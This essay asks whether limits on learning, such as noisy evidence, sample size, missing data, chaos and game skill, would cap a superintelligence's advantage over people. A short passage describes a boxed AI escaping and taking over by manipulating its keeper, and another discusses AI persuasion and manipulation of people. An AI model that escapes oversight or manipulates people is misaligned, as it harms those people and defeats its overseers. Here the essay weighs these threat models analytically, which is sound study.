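Extra information still helps the gambler, even though noise slows the growth of his fortune. Going from 60% to 70% accuracy doubles his edge, from an average of 20 cents per dollar staked to 40 cents, and roughly quadruples the growth rate. After 100 bets, the typical fortune has grown about 7-fold at 60% and about 3,700-fold at 70%. In this game returns increase, because each extra point of accuracy adds more to the growth rate than the one before. But accuracy itself may become harder to improve, so we can't tell from the table whether returns to intelligence increase or diminish.

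Kelly states that this compounding requires a gambler who can reinvest winnings and choose the size of each bet. He imagines a gambler whose wife allows a one-dollar bet each week and no reinvestment. That gambler should bet the whole dollar, and would gain an average of 20 cents a week if right 60% of the time and 40 cents if right 70% of the time, so doubling the edge only doubles the gain. When a racetrack keeps part of the money, a moderate advantage in knowledge can decide whether betting is worthwhile at all. If a winning dollar returns $1.60 instead of $2, a bettor who is right 60% of the time gets back an average of 96 cents per dollar and should not bet. One who is right 70% of the time gets back $1.12 and can still double a fortune in about 56 bets.

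Two people with the same wire can still do unequally well. Suppose the wire sends each result three times, and each copy is independently wrong 40% of the time. A gambler who reads only the first copy doubles the money in about 34 bets. One who goes with the majority and always stakes the same fraction is right 64.8% of the time and needs about 16. A third gambler notices that the majority is right 77% of the time when all three copies agree but only 60% of the time when they are split. This gambler stakes 54% of the fortune when the copies agree and 20% when they are split, and needs about 12 bets. All three have the same evidence, so the difference between 34 bets and 12 is due entirely to how well they use it. But nobody can do better than 12 without a better wire, and even a far more intelligent gambler would make the same bets as the third.

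### Too few observations

Kelly's gambler knows how often the wire is wrong, but in most real situations someone has to learn a source's error rate by recording when it is right and wrong, which takes longer than people tend to expect.

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 55% of the time, and an observer wants to tell which, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case. Each head makes the biased coin 1.1 times as likely relative to the fair one, because $0.55/0.5 = 1.1$, and each tail makes it 0.9 times as likely. The product of these factors is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly all the tosses favour one coin over the other. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the best possible test compares this ratio with a threshold (Mendez, 2014, *Information Theory with Applications*). Any other test of the same tosses makes more errors of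 one kind for a given rate of errors of the other.

For a coin, the ratio depends only on the number of heads, so the best test is to count them. In 1,080 tosses, a fair coin gives 540 heads on average and the biased coin gives 594. The natural cutoff is halfway between, at 567. The number of heads has a standard deviation of about 16, so the cutoff is about 1.64 standard deviations from each average, and a normal distribution has 5% of its area beyond that point. With fewer than about 1,080 tosses, the two distributions overlap too much to keep both error rates at 5%. Nobody can do better by studying the order of heads and tails, because the order of independent tosses contains no information about the bias.

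If the bias differs from one half by a small amount $d$, the number of tosses needed is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.64}{d}\right)^2$$

Halving the difference between two probabilities quadruples the number of trials needed to tell them apart. Telling a 60% coin from a fair one takes about 270 tosses, while a 51% coin takes about 27,000. The formula also applies to events that people can't repeat at will. A general who wanted to know whether a new tactic wins 55% of battles or half of them would need over a thousand comparable battles, and even a very intelligent general could not settle the question from twenty.

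An observer who can decide when to stop needs fewer tosses. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that updating the likelihood ratio after every toss, and stopping as soon as it is extreme enough, takes the fewest observations on average of any test with the same error rates. For the 55% coin, this means stopping when the ratio reaches about 19 to 1 in either direction, which takes about 530 tosses on average, roughly half as many as a test whose length is fixed in advance. This limit on learning is closely related to the limit on how fast a gambler can get rich. A gambler who follows Kelly's rule on a 55% coin bets a tenth of the fortune on heads each time, so each toss multiplies the fortune by 1.1 or 0.9, just as it does the likelihood ratio. The fortune therefore can't grow faster than the evidence that the coin is biased.

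An observer could legitimately manage with fewer than 1,080 tosses in two ways. The observer may already know something about the coin, such as that the same factory produced a thousand others with a 55% bias. Or the observer may measure more than heads or tails. Weighing the coin and finding its centre of mass might show the bias without any tosses. Both methods depend on evidence beyond the toss results, but an intelligent observer is more likely to think to look for it.

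A contest may not require close to 95% confidence either. After 100 tosses, the best test for the 55% coin picks the right answer about 69% of the time. A scientist would be unwise to publish on that basis, but a trader or commander who was right 69% of the time while rivals were guessing would have a considerable edge. An agent that can take many separate gambles doesn't need the certainty that 100 tosses can't provide. The limit on sample size matters far more when everything depends on one decision.

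### Missing data

A larger survey doesn't solve a missing-data problem like the one Dominitz and Manski describe, in which people refuse to answer questions about their income, whereas more tosses eventually settle the question about the coin. Their argument, published in September 2025 and revised in May 2026, is the most detailed case so far that AI will not surpass people at a whole class of problems.

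Suppose a survey asks a yes-or-no question, 60% of people answer, and 70% of those say yes. The people who said yes make up $0.6 \times 0.7 = 42\%$ of everyone in the survey. If all the others would have said no, the true share is 42%. If they would all have said yes, it is $42\% + 40\% = 82\%$. In general, when a fraction $r$ of people respond and a fraction $m$ of the respondents say yes, the true share lies in the interval

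$$[\,rm,\; rm + (1-r)\,]$$

The width of the interval is $1-r$, the fraction of people who didn't answer. It doesn't depend on how many people were surveyed, so a larger sample lets us estimate the ends of the interval more precisely, but they stay at 42% and 82%.

Real surveys can be much worse. In May 2024, 54.4% of the respondents in an American election poll supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Without assumptions about the rest, Trump's true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Pollsters report a much more precise figure because they assume that people who don't respond have the same preferences as similar people who do. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", and nothing in the poll can confirm it.

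Medicine has the same difficulty, but following up with non-respondents can't remove it, because a patient either takes a drug or doesn't, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. If half of a group takes the drug and 70% of them recover, the share who would have recovered had everyone taken it lies between 35% and 85%. A randomised trial solves this by making the two halves alike on average, which justifies assuming that 70% of the other half would also have recovered with the drug. When patients drop out or stop taking their tablets, some of the uncertainty returns. Randomising also requires the power to decide who gets the drug, so an observer who can only read the records can't do it, however intelligent.

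Researchers can narrow the interval by making assumptions. In the survey example, suppose the people who didn't answer differ from those who did by at most ten percentage points, so that between 60% and 80% of them would have said yes. The true share then lies between 66% and 74%. If the two groups are exactly alike, it is 70%. Manski's law of decreasing credibility states that the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. A researcher can choose a wide interval that is almost certainly right or a precise number that depends on a guess. Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for reporting the precise number as though it were a finding.

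Even with a modest assumption about non-respondents, a poll may not show whether a candidate has a majority. If support for Trump among people who ignored the 2024 poll was within five points of his support among those who answered it, his overall support was between about 49% and 59%, which doesn't quite establish that he had a majority. Researchers have compared thousands of state polls with the election results, and that record might show how far the two groups usually differ. But using it means assuming that non-respondents in 2024 resembled those of earlier years, which is least safe when politics is changing quickly.

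Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI systems of the current kind will do better than people at finding credible assumptions. Their evidence is that published machine learning research shows the same habits they criticise in statisticians. Programs fill gaps in the data with invented values, usually on the assumption that the data are missing at random. Dominitz and Manski found no published work in the field that instead reports an interval based on weaker assumptions. They also reject the argument that the assumption becomes safe once a system knows enough about each person, and give wages as an example. Economists observe wages only for people who work, and people tend to work when the wage on offer is good enough, so observed wages tend to differ from those offered to people who don't work. Adding details such as age and schooling doesn't necessarily remove this difference, and in some cases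 increases it.

Dominitz and Manski are right that a machine can't work out the missing answers from the ones it has. But their evidence bears only indirectly on whether a machine would be no better than a person at finding a way round the missing data. Published methods show how researchers have designed statistical software, but not what a capable AI system would suggest if someone gave it the survey and asked what else could be found out. Dominitz and Manski report no experiment in which people and machines propose assumptions about the same missing data and someone later checks those assumptions against the truth. They also allow that AI may one day find a better approach that nobody can now imagine, though they firmly believe the current kind of AI won't.

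The survey example shows what a better reasoner might do. Suppose that a printing error sent a reminder letter to half of the households, chosen in effect at random, and that 80% of those households answered instead of 60%. Suppose also that only half of the additional people said yes. Among households that got the letter, 52% are now known to be yes and 20% are unknown, so the true share is between 52% and 72%. Because chance decided who got the letter, the same interval applies to the whole population. This is a natural experiment, in which an accident serves the same purpose as a deliberate trial. It halves the width of the interval using information already in the survey firm's files, but someone had to realise that the printing error mattered.

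A more credible assumption can help as much as new data. If the question was "Have you ever cheated on your taxes?", people who refused to answer have probably cheated at least as often as people who answered. Assuming this narrows the interval from 42–82% to 70–82%. The assumption depends on background knowledge about people and tax collectors, and a well-read AI system has a lot of such knowledge. The AI system may have no advantage over a sensible pollster on the tax question, but it might have one on a question about enzyme chemistry or Bolivian land law, where few people know enough to say which assumptions are plausible.

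A good reasoner can also make a better decision without narrowing the interval. Someone who has to give a single figure for the original survey might say 70%, as most pollsters would, and could be wrong by as much as 28 points. The middle of the interval, 62%, can't be wrong by more than 20 points. Dominitz and Manski favour this approach, which keeps the largest possible loss small, but they don't claim it is the only reasonable one. In a contest where both sides lack the same information, the side that recognises how much is missing may avoid the worst mistakes.

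Sometimes the evidence needed to answer a question doesn't exist. Dominitz and Manski point out that Earth's climate has only one history, and several models fit it fairly well. A superintelligence could rule out some of them with better physics, but it couldn't rerun the twentieth century with less carbon dioxide. Where no one kept records and no natural experiment provides a comparison, greater intelligence can't narrow the range of answers consistent with the evidence.

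### How close people are to the limits

A limit on what anyone can learn is little help in predicting a contest between people and machines unless people are already near that limit. In Kelly's game the limit is known exactly, so researchers can measure how close people come to it.

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of coming up heads. Players could keep what they won up to $250, but they learned of this maximum only when they came close to it. Haghani and Dewey calculated that someone who bet a constant 10% to 20% of the account on heads had a 95% chance of reaching the maximum.

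Only 21% of the players reached the maximum payout, and 28% lost nearly everything. Eighteen bet their whole account on a single toss. Some bet more after losing, and 41 of the 61 bet on tails at least once. Only five had heard of Kelly's formula, and two of those still did badly.

*Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (Viswanathan, 2016) defends some of this behaviour. A player with savings outside the game can rationally stake a large share of the $25, because it is a small part of their wealth. That may explain some of the large bets, but it doesn't explain betting on tails, which loses 20 cents per dollar on average. Nearly half the players bet on tails more than five times, although three-quarters of those who were asked afterwards and answered said they believed the coin favoured heads.

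So educated people with complete information about a very simple game fell far short of the limit, although a formula short enough to fit on a business card would have brought them close to it. Someone who has the formula gains almost nothing from being more intelligent, and even a superintelligence would have a negligible advantage over them in this game. How near people get to a limit therefore depends on their tools and knowledge as well as their intelligence.

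François Chollet argues that extra intelligence soon stops helping much. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he called for a definition of intelligence that would let researchers compare AI systems with each other and with people. In posts from March 2026, which Noah Smith quotes on Noahpinion, he describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio measures how well a system converts experience into an ability to handle new situations. On this view, a perfectly intelligent system would learn as much from each observation as the observation allows, and no system could learn more. Chollet concedes that clever people are not quite at this optimum individually, and tools are important to his argument.

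The example of the three gamblers with the repeating wire shows that Chollet is right about the optimum. There is a best way to use a given source of evidence, and the third gambler has found it. Chollet also claims that people are close to the optimum in general, but this is a conjecture, and in the posts he doesn't measure how close they are. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar but narrower claim about people who forecast political events.

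In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the blogger Alex Towell argues that tools don't make up for what brains lack. A notebook can store 500 variables, but the person using it can still think about only around seven at once. If a pattern involves all 500 together and doesn't show up in any small group of them, the person won't find it by using the notebook. Towell's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, which depends on interactions among many of the protein's components. Biologists had worked on the problem for decades with notebooks, databases and supercomputers.

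AlphaFold is a good counterexample to the claim that people with tools can do whatever a machine can, unless AlphaFold itself counts as one of the tools. Towell also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of learning is best for every possible problem. He concludes that people must be poor at the kinds of problem they didn't evolve to solve. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because it covers every conceivable problem, including vast numbers with no pattern, and people could still be good at all the kinds that arise in the real world. The evidence that they aren't good at at least one of those kinds comes from AlphaFold.

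Smith's essay of July 2026 makes a similar case more broadly. He takes the idea of a ceiling seriously and had suggested it himself a year earlier. He wrote then that Terence Tao, one of the greatest living mathematicians, would sound superhuman on mathematics but like a fairly smart ordinary person when choosing a place for lunch. There may be no better way to choose lunch than how thoughtful people already do it. But Smith thinks the world may also contain what he calls "cloud laws", regularities that are real and useful but too complicated for any person to grasp or explain. Linguists tried for decades to write down the rules of human communication, without much success. Language models then learned to produce fluent text, and nobody can state the rules they use. Smith suggests that economies, turbulent air and the hot gases in fusion reactors might have similar regularities.

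Language was an unusually favourable case. People had written an enormous amount of text, and the patterns were certainly there, because human brains had been using them all along. No one knows whether economies have comparable patterns, and their histories are much shorter than the written record of any major language. The data-processing inequality also applies to cloud laws, so a machine can find one only if the data contain traces of it. Smith presents the idea only as a possibility. But if he is right about even a few fields, human performance in those fields is no guide to how much can be learned from the data.

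Smith also gives an example in which the data don't exist yet. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says nobody knows how to do this, not even the people at Zeiss, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees. Refiners of rare-earth metals depend on similar skills. He imagines them fitting their workers with recording glasses and gloves, and their plants with sensors, so that an AI system could look for improvements. Many of its suggestions would fail when the company tried them, and the results would guide the next ones. An outsider without the sensors or the factory would have no data to analyse.

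Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the classical theory of information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. This is a deeper reason why the mathematical limits may lie far above what people achieve. An observer with that much power would know the best move in every chess position as soon as it had read the rules, because the moves follow from the rules by logic. Practice would add no information. Yet AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules and played against itself, became far stronger than any person. By the classical theory, it learned almost nothing, which Finzi and colleagues regard as a sign that the theory measures the wrong thing for real learners.

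Epiplexity is a proposed measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. An example of such structure comes from Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power could run the rules forward. A limited observer does better to notice that certain clusters of squares travel across the grid like objects, and to learn how these behave, even though objects aren't part of the rules. Computing can therefore give a real observer new and useful knowledge. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which concerns everything the evidence implies, whether or not anyone has worked it out.

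Limited computing power also restricts what an observer can learn from evidence. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short secret key into a long string of digits. If the generator is good, no observer with realistic computing power can tell the digits from coin tosses without the key. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict them completely.

The same example shows why it is so hard to tell how close people are to the limit in fields such as politics or economics. Forecasters without the key could study a pseudorandom string for a century, never beat 50% accuracy, and reasonably conclude that their 50% error rate was irreducible, even though anyone with the key could predict every digit. Failure to find a pattern is some evidence that none exists, but it isn't proof.

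The error rate of the best forecaster found so far shows only that the irreducible error is no higher than that. Showing that it is no lower requires knowing how the events come about. Haghani and Dewey knew this about their coin because they had programmed it, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about wars or stock markets. A proof that some limit exists doesn't show whether people are at 99% of it or 5%. If several very different methods all stop improving at the same point, a nearby limit becomes more plausible, but they may all be using the same inadequate data or missing the same pattern.

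In mathematics, the axioms already determine the answers to many open questions, so solving one may require no new data. Smith mentions that in 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about systems of polynomial equations that had been open for 87 years. Finding the counterexample required no new data. Chollet could reply that the model succeeded through speed and memory, and he might be right, but that would make no difference to a human rival, because the model still got more out of the same starting point.

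Even if people are very close to the limit in some field, someone slightly closer to it may still beat them. For example, if two bettors follow Kelly's rule with the same odds, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 61%, the better one typically has about 50% more money after 100 bets and about 70 times as much after 1,000. Chollet would call a single percentage point marginal, which is true for one bet. Its effect over a longer run depends on how many bets there are and on whether anyone will keep offering the same odds to a player who keeps winning.

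## Chaos: what cannot be predicted and what can still be controlled

Uncertainty is the same on every toss of a biased coin, but in a chaotic system it grows until a forecast is no better than a guess, even for someone who knows every law governing the system. Critics of the takeoff argument therefore often cite chaos as a limit even for a superintelligence.

### How a pinball becomes unpredictable

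Jeffrey Heninger worked through a simple case in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts. Three disks of radius $R$ stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with a gap $L$ between each pair. A ball bounces among them without losing speed.

Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance $b$ to one side of the disk's centre. It strikes the disk at a point where the surface is tilted by an angle $\theta$, with $b = R\sin\theta$, and the bounce changes its direction by an amount that depends on $2\theta$. Now imagine a second ball with the same velocity, on a parallel line a tiny distance $db_0$ further out. It strikes where the tilt differs by $d\theta = db_0/(R\cos\theta)$, so the two balls leave at an angle of $2\,d\theta$ to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between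 them is at least

$$db_1 \ge 2L\,d\theta = \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db_0 \ge \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0$$

The last step holds because a cosine is never greater than 1. If $R$ is 2 cm and $L$ is 5 cm, the distance grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of at least $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, so an error of $10^{-10}$ metres, about the width of an atom, becomes at least about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball would hit the next disk in the middle, the other would miss it.

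Turning the formula round gives the prediction horizon. If the starting error is $\delta$ and the largest error the observer can tolerate is $\Delta$, the number of predictable bounces is at most

$$N = \frac{\ln(\Delta/\delta)}{\ln(2L/R)}$$

If errors in a chaotic system grow smoothly as $e^{\lambda t}$, the horizon is $T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(\Delta/\delta)$. Here $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, and $1/\lambda$ is the Lyapunov time, the time an error takes to grow about 2.7-fold.

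Better measurement extends the forecast only slowly, because the number of predictable bounces grows with the logarithm of the accuracy. With a tolerance of 2 cm, a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows a forecast of about three bounces. Each thousandfold improvement in accuracy adds $\ln 1000/\ln 5$, or about 4.3 bounces.

Heninger argues that nobody could ever locate the ball to better than an atom's width, and cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which sets a minimum on the combined uncertainty in an object's position and velocity. For something as heavy as a pinball, the principle allows much greater precision. The starting position of an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second could in theory be known to within about $10^{-17}$ metres. That would make about 22 bounces predictable, although the motion of atoms in the disks would ruin the forecast well before then. This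 correction barely weakens the argument, because measuring ten million times more precisely than an atom's width would add only ten predictable bounces.

### What Heninger and Johnson conclude about superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos to question the assumption that a superintelligence would have ample room to outperform people in almost every domain. That room can be small because a task is easy, as in tic-tac-toe, where most children learn to force a draw, or because a task is so hard that nobody could do it well. They place detailed prediction of chaotic systems in the second group, and conclude that intelligence has diminishing returns in a system that can be proven chaotic.

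Strictly, the logarithm describes how prediction improves with better measurement. Once an agent can do the geometry, extra intelligence helps it predict more bounces only if it also designs a better camera or a smoother ball. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often a ball visits each disk, even when it couldn't predict the next visit. In some systems, however, the statistics also drift unpredictably, so it couldn't predict those either.

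Heninger and Johnson's argument works well against stories like the one in their *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023), in which an AI confined to a box says something to its keeper. The keeper then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person, which starts a chain of events that ends with the AI controlling deadly factories. Nobody could calculate such a chain in advance, because somewhere along it the outcome would depend on a detail too small to measure. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman go further than Heninger and Johnson, and think people assisted by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence over long horizons.

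Heninger and Johnson make their boldest claims about human brains. They estimate that chaos in neurons typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second. Even the most exact copy of a brain that physics allows would therefore stop matching the original's chaotic behavior within about a second. An AI couldn't try thousands of arguments on a simulated copy of someone and then use the one that worked. Heninger and Johnson think this makes people harder to manipulate. They suggest checking this against the most effective brainwashing that people have achieved, though they hadn't done so themselves.

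The evidence that brains are chaotic is mixed. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments that found chaos in single neurons, in small networks and in epileptic seizures. Researchers disagree about whether the electrical activity of a normal brain is chaotic or just noisy. More recently, *Chaotic Dynamics and Effects of Cognitive State in Human Single Neurons* reported signs of chaos in recordings of more than 1,800 neurons from people doing a memory task.

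Chaotic neurons don't necessarily make a person's behaviour unpredictable. Nobody can say which of your neurons will fire when a stranger asks your name, but your answer is easy to predict. RIKEN (2024), a Japanese research institute, described a model network in which chaos makes individual neurons fire irregularly, but their average activity over time still reliably indicates where an object is. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell normally fires chaotically, but the firing becomes regular when the animal meets a smell it knows.

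A manipulator rarely needs to predict exactly how one person will react. An advertiser who raises the share of people who buy from 2% to 3% has done very well, even without knowing in advance which people will buy. Experiments on persuasion measure this kind of shift. Chaos makes complete control of a person implausible, but it gives much less protection against someone who only needs to change the odds, or who can talk to many people and carry on with those who respond.

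### Gwern's reply: skill without long forecasts

The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote a long, scornful reply to the pinball essay. He accepts the calculation but denies that it shows anything about skill, because it leaves out the player. In his view, the number 12 doesn't matter to the argument, since Heninger would have reached the same conclusion with a limit of 120 bounces, or 1,200.

Gwern's first piece of evidence comes from Heninger's essay, which describes how professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a high-scoring ramp, and let the ramp return it to the flipper. This mostly keeps the ball out of the regions where its path is chaotic. A very good player can keep going until they get tired, so the highest possible score may be enormous even though no one can predict the path of a ball loose among the disks. Heninger remarks that this makes the game boring, but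 that doesn't matter to a player who wants points.

When an agent can't avoid the chaos, fast feedback can replace a long forecast. Suppose a machine can measure the ball's position and correct its course after every bounce, both to within a tenth of a millimetre. The error grows to roughly half a millimetre by the next disk, where the machine corrects it again. The machine never has to predict more than one bounce ahead, and it could in principle keep the ball between the disks indefinitely. If it could act only after every fifth bounce, an error of a tenth of a millimetre would grow to about 30 cm between corrections, and the ball would escape.

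Gwern treats speed, accurate prediction and strong interventions as partial substitutes for one another. The hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is chaotic and would escape almost at once if unconfined, but fast and fairly simple control systems can hold it in place. A rigid pendulum will balance upside down without any prediction if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. Researchers in Tokyo built a robot hand that, like the machine that films the spinning coins, relies on a camera. It always wins at rock-paper-scissors by filming the human hand at high speed and finishing its own move a few milliseconds later.

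Chaos can also make a system easier to steer. A deliberate push grows fivefold per bounce, just as an error does, so shifting the pinball by only about a thousandth of a millimetre now moves it 2 cm six bounces later. In the 1980s, NASA used this kind of sensitivity to send an old spacecraft to a comet with the little fuel it had left and several passes of the Moon.

Gwern's claim about small pushes needs a qualification, because an agent can aim a push only as far ahead as it can predict. With a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, a shift of a thousandth of a millimetre would change where the ball ends up, but the player wouldn't know whether the change was for better or worse, so the smallest useful push is about as large as the measurement error.

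Finally, an agent may be able to change the game. Gwern lists ways to get a high pinball score despite the chaos, including steering the ball with magnets, opening the back of the machine, paying a professional to play, and faking a photograph of the scoreboard. Likewise, someone worried about hurricanes could spend decades changing taxes and insurance rules so that fewer people build houses on the coast, rather than trying to forecast or divert the storms.

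Gwern cites an economic model that makes part of this argument precise. In *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It*, Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen (2021) study someone who keeps adjusting to a changing environment, at a cost each time. The ability to predict the near future can be much more valuable than the ability to predict the distant future, even when adjusting is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. For example, a shop that reorders stock every week needs a good forecast for next week far more than one for next year. The advantage of short-term prediction disappears for a decision that nobody can revise, such as where to build a dam.

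The physics supports Heninger's claim that no agent can predict the ball's path beyond a small number of bounces, but not his further claim that if you can't predict what will happen, you "cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently ...". Heninger and Johnson come close to conceding elsewhere that the second claim is unsupported. AI Impacts lists three caveats: people can sometimes engineer chaos out of a system, make it irrelevant to their aims, or control it.

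Gwern's reply has limits too, because feedback works only while an agent stays in contact with the system and can act within the prediction horizon. AI Impacts adds that corrections must be of the same kind as the disturbances. If chaos in a brain amplified the motion of single atoms, full control would require adjusting atoms inside the skull. In a contest, other people also get feedback and can undo a small push before it grows. Neither essay measures how often these limits would matter in a real struggle for power.

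### The weather

Meteorologists have studied the limits of prediction in a real chaotic system for more than half a century. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar limit of about two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. They found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolating from this gave the limit.

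In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed a stricter limit on prediction. In the pinball formula, each thousandfold improvement in measurement gains the same 4.3 bounces. In the atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones, because a gust changes in minutes while a storm system changes over days. Suppose an error takes seven days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest ones, half as long to reach the medium size from the next size down, and so on. The total is $7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + \dots$ days, which never exceeds 14 however small the first error is. Some meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect. If it holds, even almost perfectly precise instruments couldn't extend forecasts beyond a fixed number of days.

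Later estimates are slightly longer. A 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues found that cutting the error in today's starting measurements tenfold would extend useful forecasts to about 15 days in the middle latitudes. In other simulations, the limit was about 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics.

AI has greatly improved forecasts inside this limit. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) note in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that AI models have beaten the best physics-based models at forecasts of up to ten days, and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster once trained. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI system alongside its physics-based one since July 2025. Kocsis and Baran (2026) report in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* that the AI system produces forecasts ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy. *WeatherNext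 3* (2026) calls the gap between the Centre's physics-based forecasts and those of AI models generally quite large.

This success overturned researchers' earlier estimate that forecasting the weather purely from past records would take about $10^{30}$ years of data. AI models learned to do it from about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what followed, though people had taken it as a limit on every method. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that neural networks instead learn general rules for how weather develops, and can apply what they learn in one region to another.

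AI weather models also reproduce chaos poorly. When researchers change the starting conditions very slightly, the forecasts at first drift apart much more slowly than those of physics-based models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions such as individual gusts. They tested the idea on a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them about seven times as accurately as one given all the variables at short intervals.

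They found the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, a Chinese AI weather model. The version that forecasts in one-day steps is useful for 9.3 days, while the version that uses one-hour steps is useful for only 2.0. The one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, so it has more chances to add errors of its own, which may explain some of the difference. But in the simplified atmosphere, small errors in the slow variables also grew about eight times more slowly in the network trained without the fast ones. These networks seem to do better because they learn the average effect of small, chaotic motions without picking up the errors that come with them.

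Vonich and Hakim present the most direct challenge to the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to rerun forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with the actual weather, calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, made those changes and repeated the process many times. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in measuring the atmosphere, and they cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. When Vonich and Hakim optimised 61 of the cases over a longer period, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

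Vonich and Hakim took this as evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for longer than meteorologists had thought. But they needed to know the weather of the following weeks to find the right starting conditions, so nobody can yet make a forecast this way. The adjustments may also compensate for GraphCast's faults instead of correcting the measurements. When they gave the adjusted conditions to Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

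Their next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), weakened the case further. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. Over ten days, this reduced the error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got from adjusting the starting conditions. If changing either one works about equally well, a good fit can't show that the original measurements were at fault. Letting the changes to the model vary from day to day raised the figure to 87%, but also made it more likely that they were simply fitting the model to weather they already knew, which would not help them forecast new weather. They now say that these results make their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result less certain.

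Some of the improvement seems to be real. When Vonich and Hakim accepted only changes to the starting conditions that helped both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, Pangu-Weather's error fell by 21%, compared with 14% without that rule. Better measurements would therefore probably improve forecasts, but nobody has shown that the forecasts would remain useful for a month. The two-week limit is based largely on computer models, and AI models that lack the butterfly effect can't show whether the real atmosphere has it.

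### When chaos does cap skill

Chaos firmly limits how much skill can help when an agent gets no feedback after it acts, can't choose its situation, and has a payoff that depends on the details of the outcome. For example, a superintelligence would do hardly any better than a child at betting, before the launch, on which disk a pinball will hit on its thirtieth bounce.

Skill can help again if any one of these conditions is relaxed. A player who can touch the ball during the game can guide it, and one who can choose the bet can bet on the second bounce instead of the thirtieth. If the payoff depends only on averages, a player doesn't need to predict individual outcomes. A casino can't predict where the roulette ball will land, but on an American wheel it keeps, on average, about 5% of the money bet.

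The Allied commanders planning the Normandy landings chose 5 to 7 June 1944 weeks ahead, because astronomers could calculate the tides and moonlight. Nobody could forecast the weather that early, so the commanders waited for the latest reports and postponed the landings from the 5th to the 6th when a storm threatened. German forecasters, who had far fewer observations from the Atlantic, missed the break in the storm that let the fleet cross.

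## Games without chance: how far better play goes

In chess, Go, Hex and noughts and crosses, both players see the whole board and chance plays no part. Apart from the advantage of moving first, only the quality of the moves decides who wins. These games show what better thinking achieves when neither luck nor missing information limits it.

### The Elo scale

Chess players measure skill by Elo ratings, which take their name from the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A's rating is $D$ points higher than player B's, A's expected score per game is

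$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives a rating of 3,545 for Stockfish, the strongest chess program, and 2,839 for Magnus Carlsen. The difference is 706 points, and $10^{-706/400}$ is about 0.017, so Stockfish's expected score is about 0.983. In a hundred games, Carlsen could hope for perhaps three draws and no wins. The figure is rough, because people and programs rarely play each other on equal terms and their rating lists are only loosely connected.

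The Elo scale is logarithmic. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) gives a player's rating as $400\log_{10}\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the player's strength. If draws are impossible, A beats B with probability $\gamma_A/(\gamma_A+\gamma_B)$. A player with a 400-point lead is therefore ten times as strong and wins, on average, ten games for every loss.

### How much more computation helps

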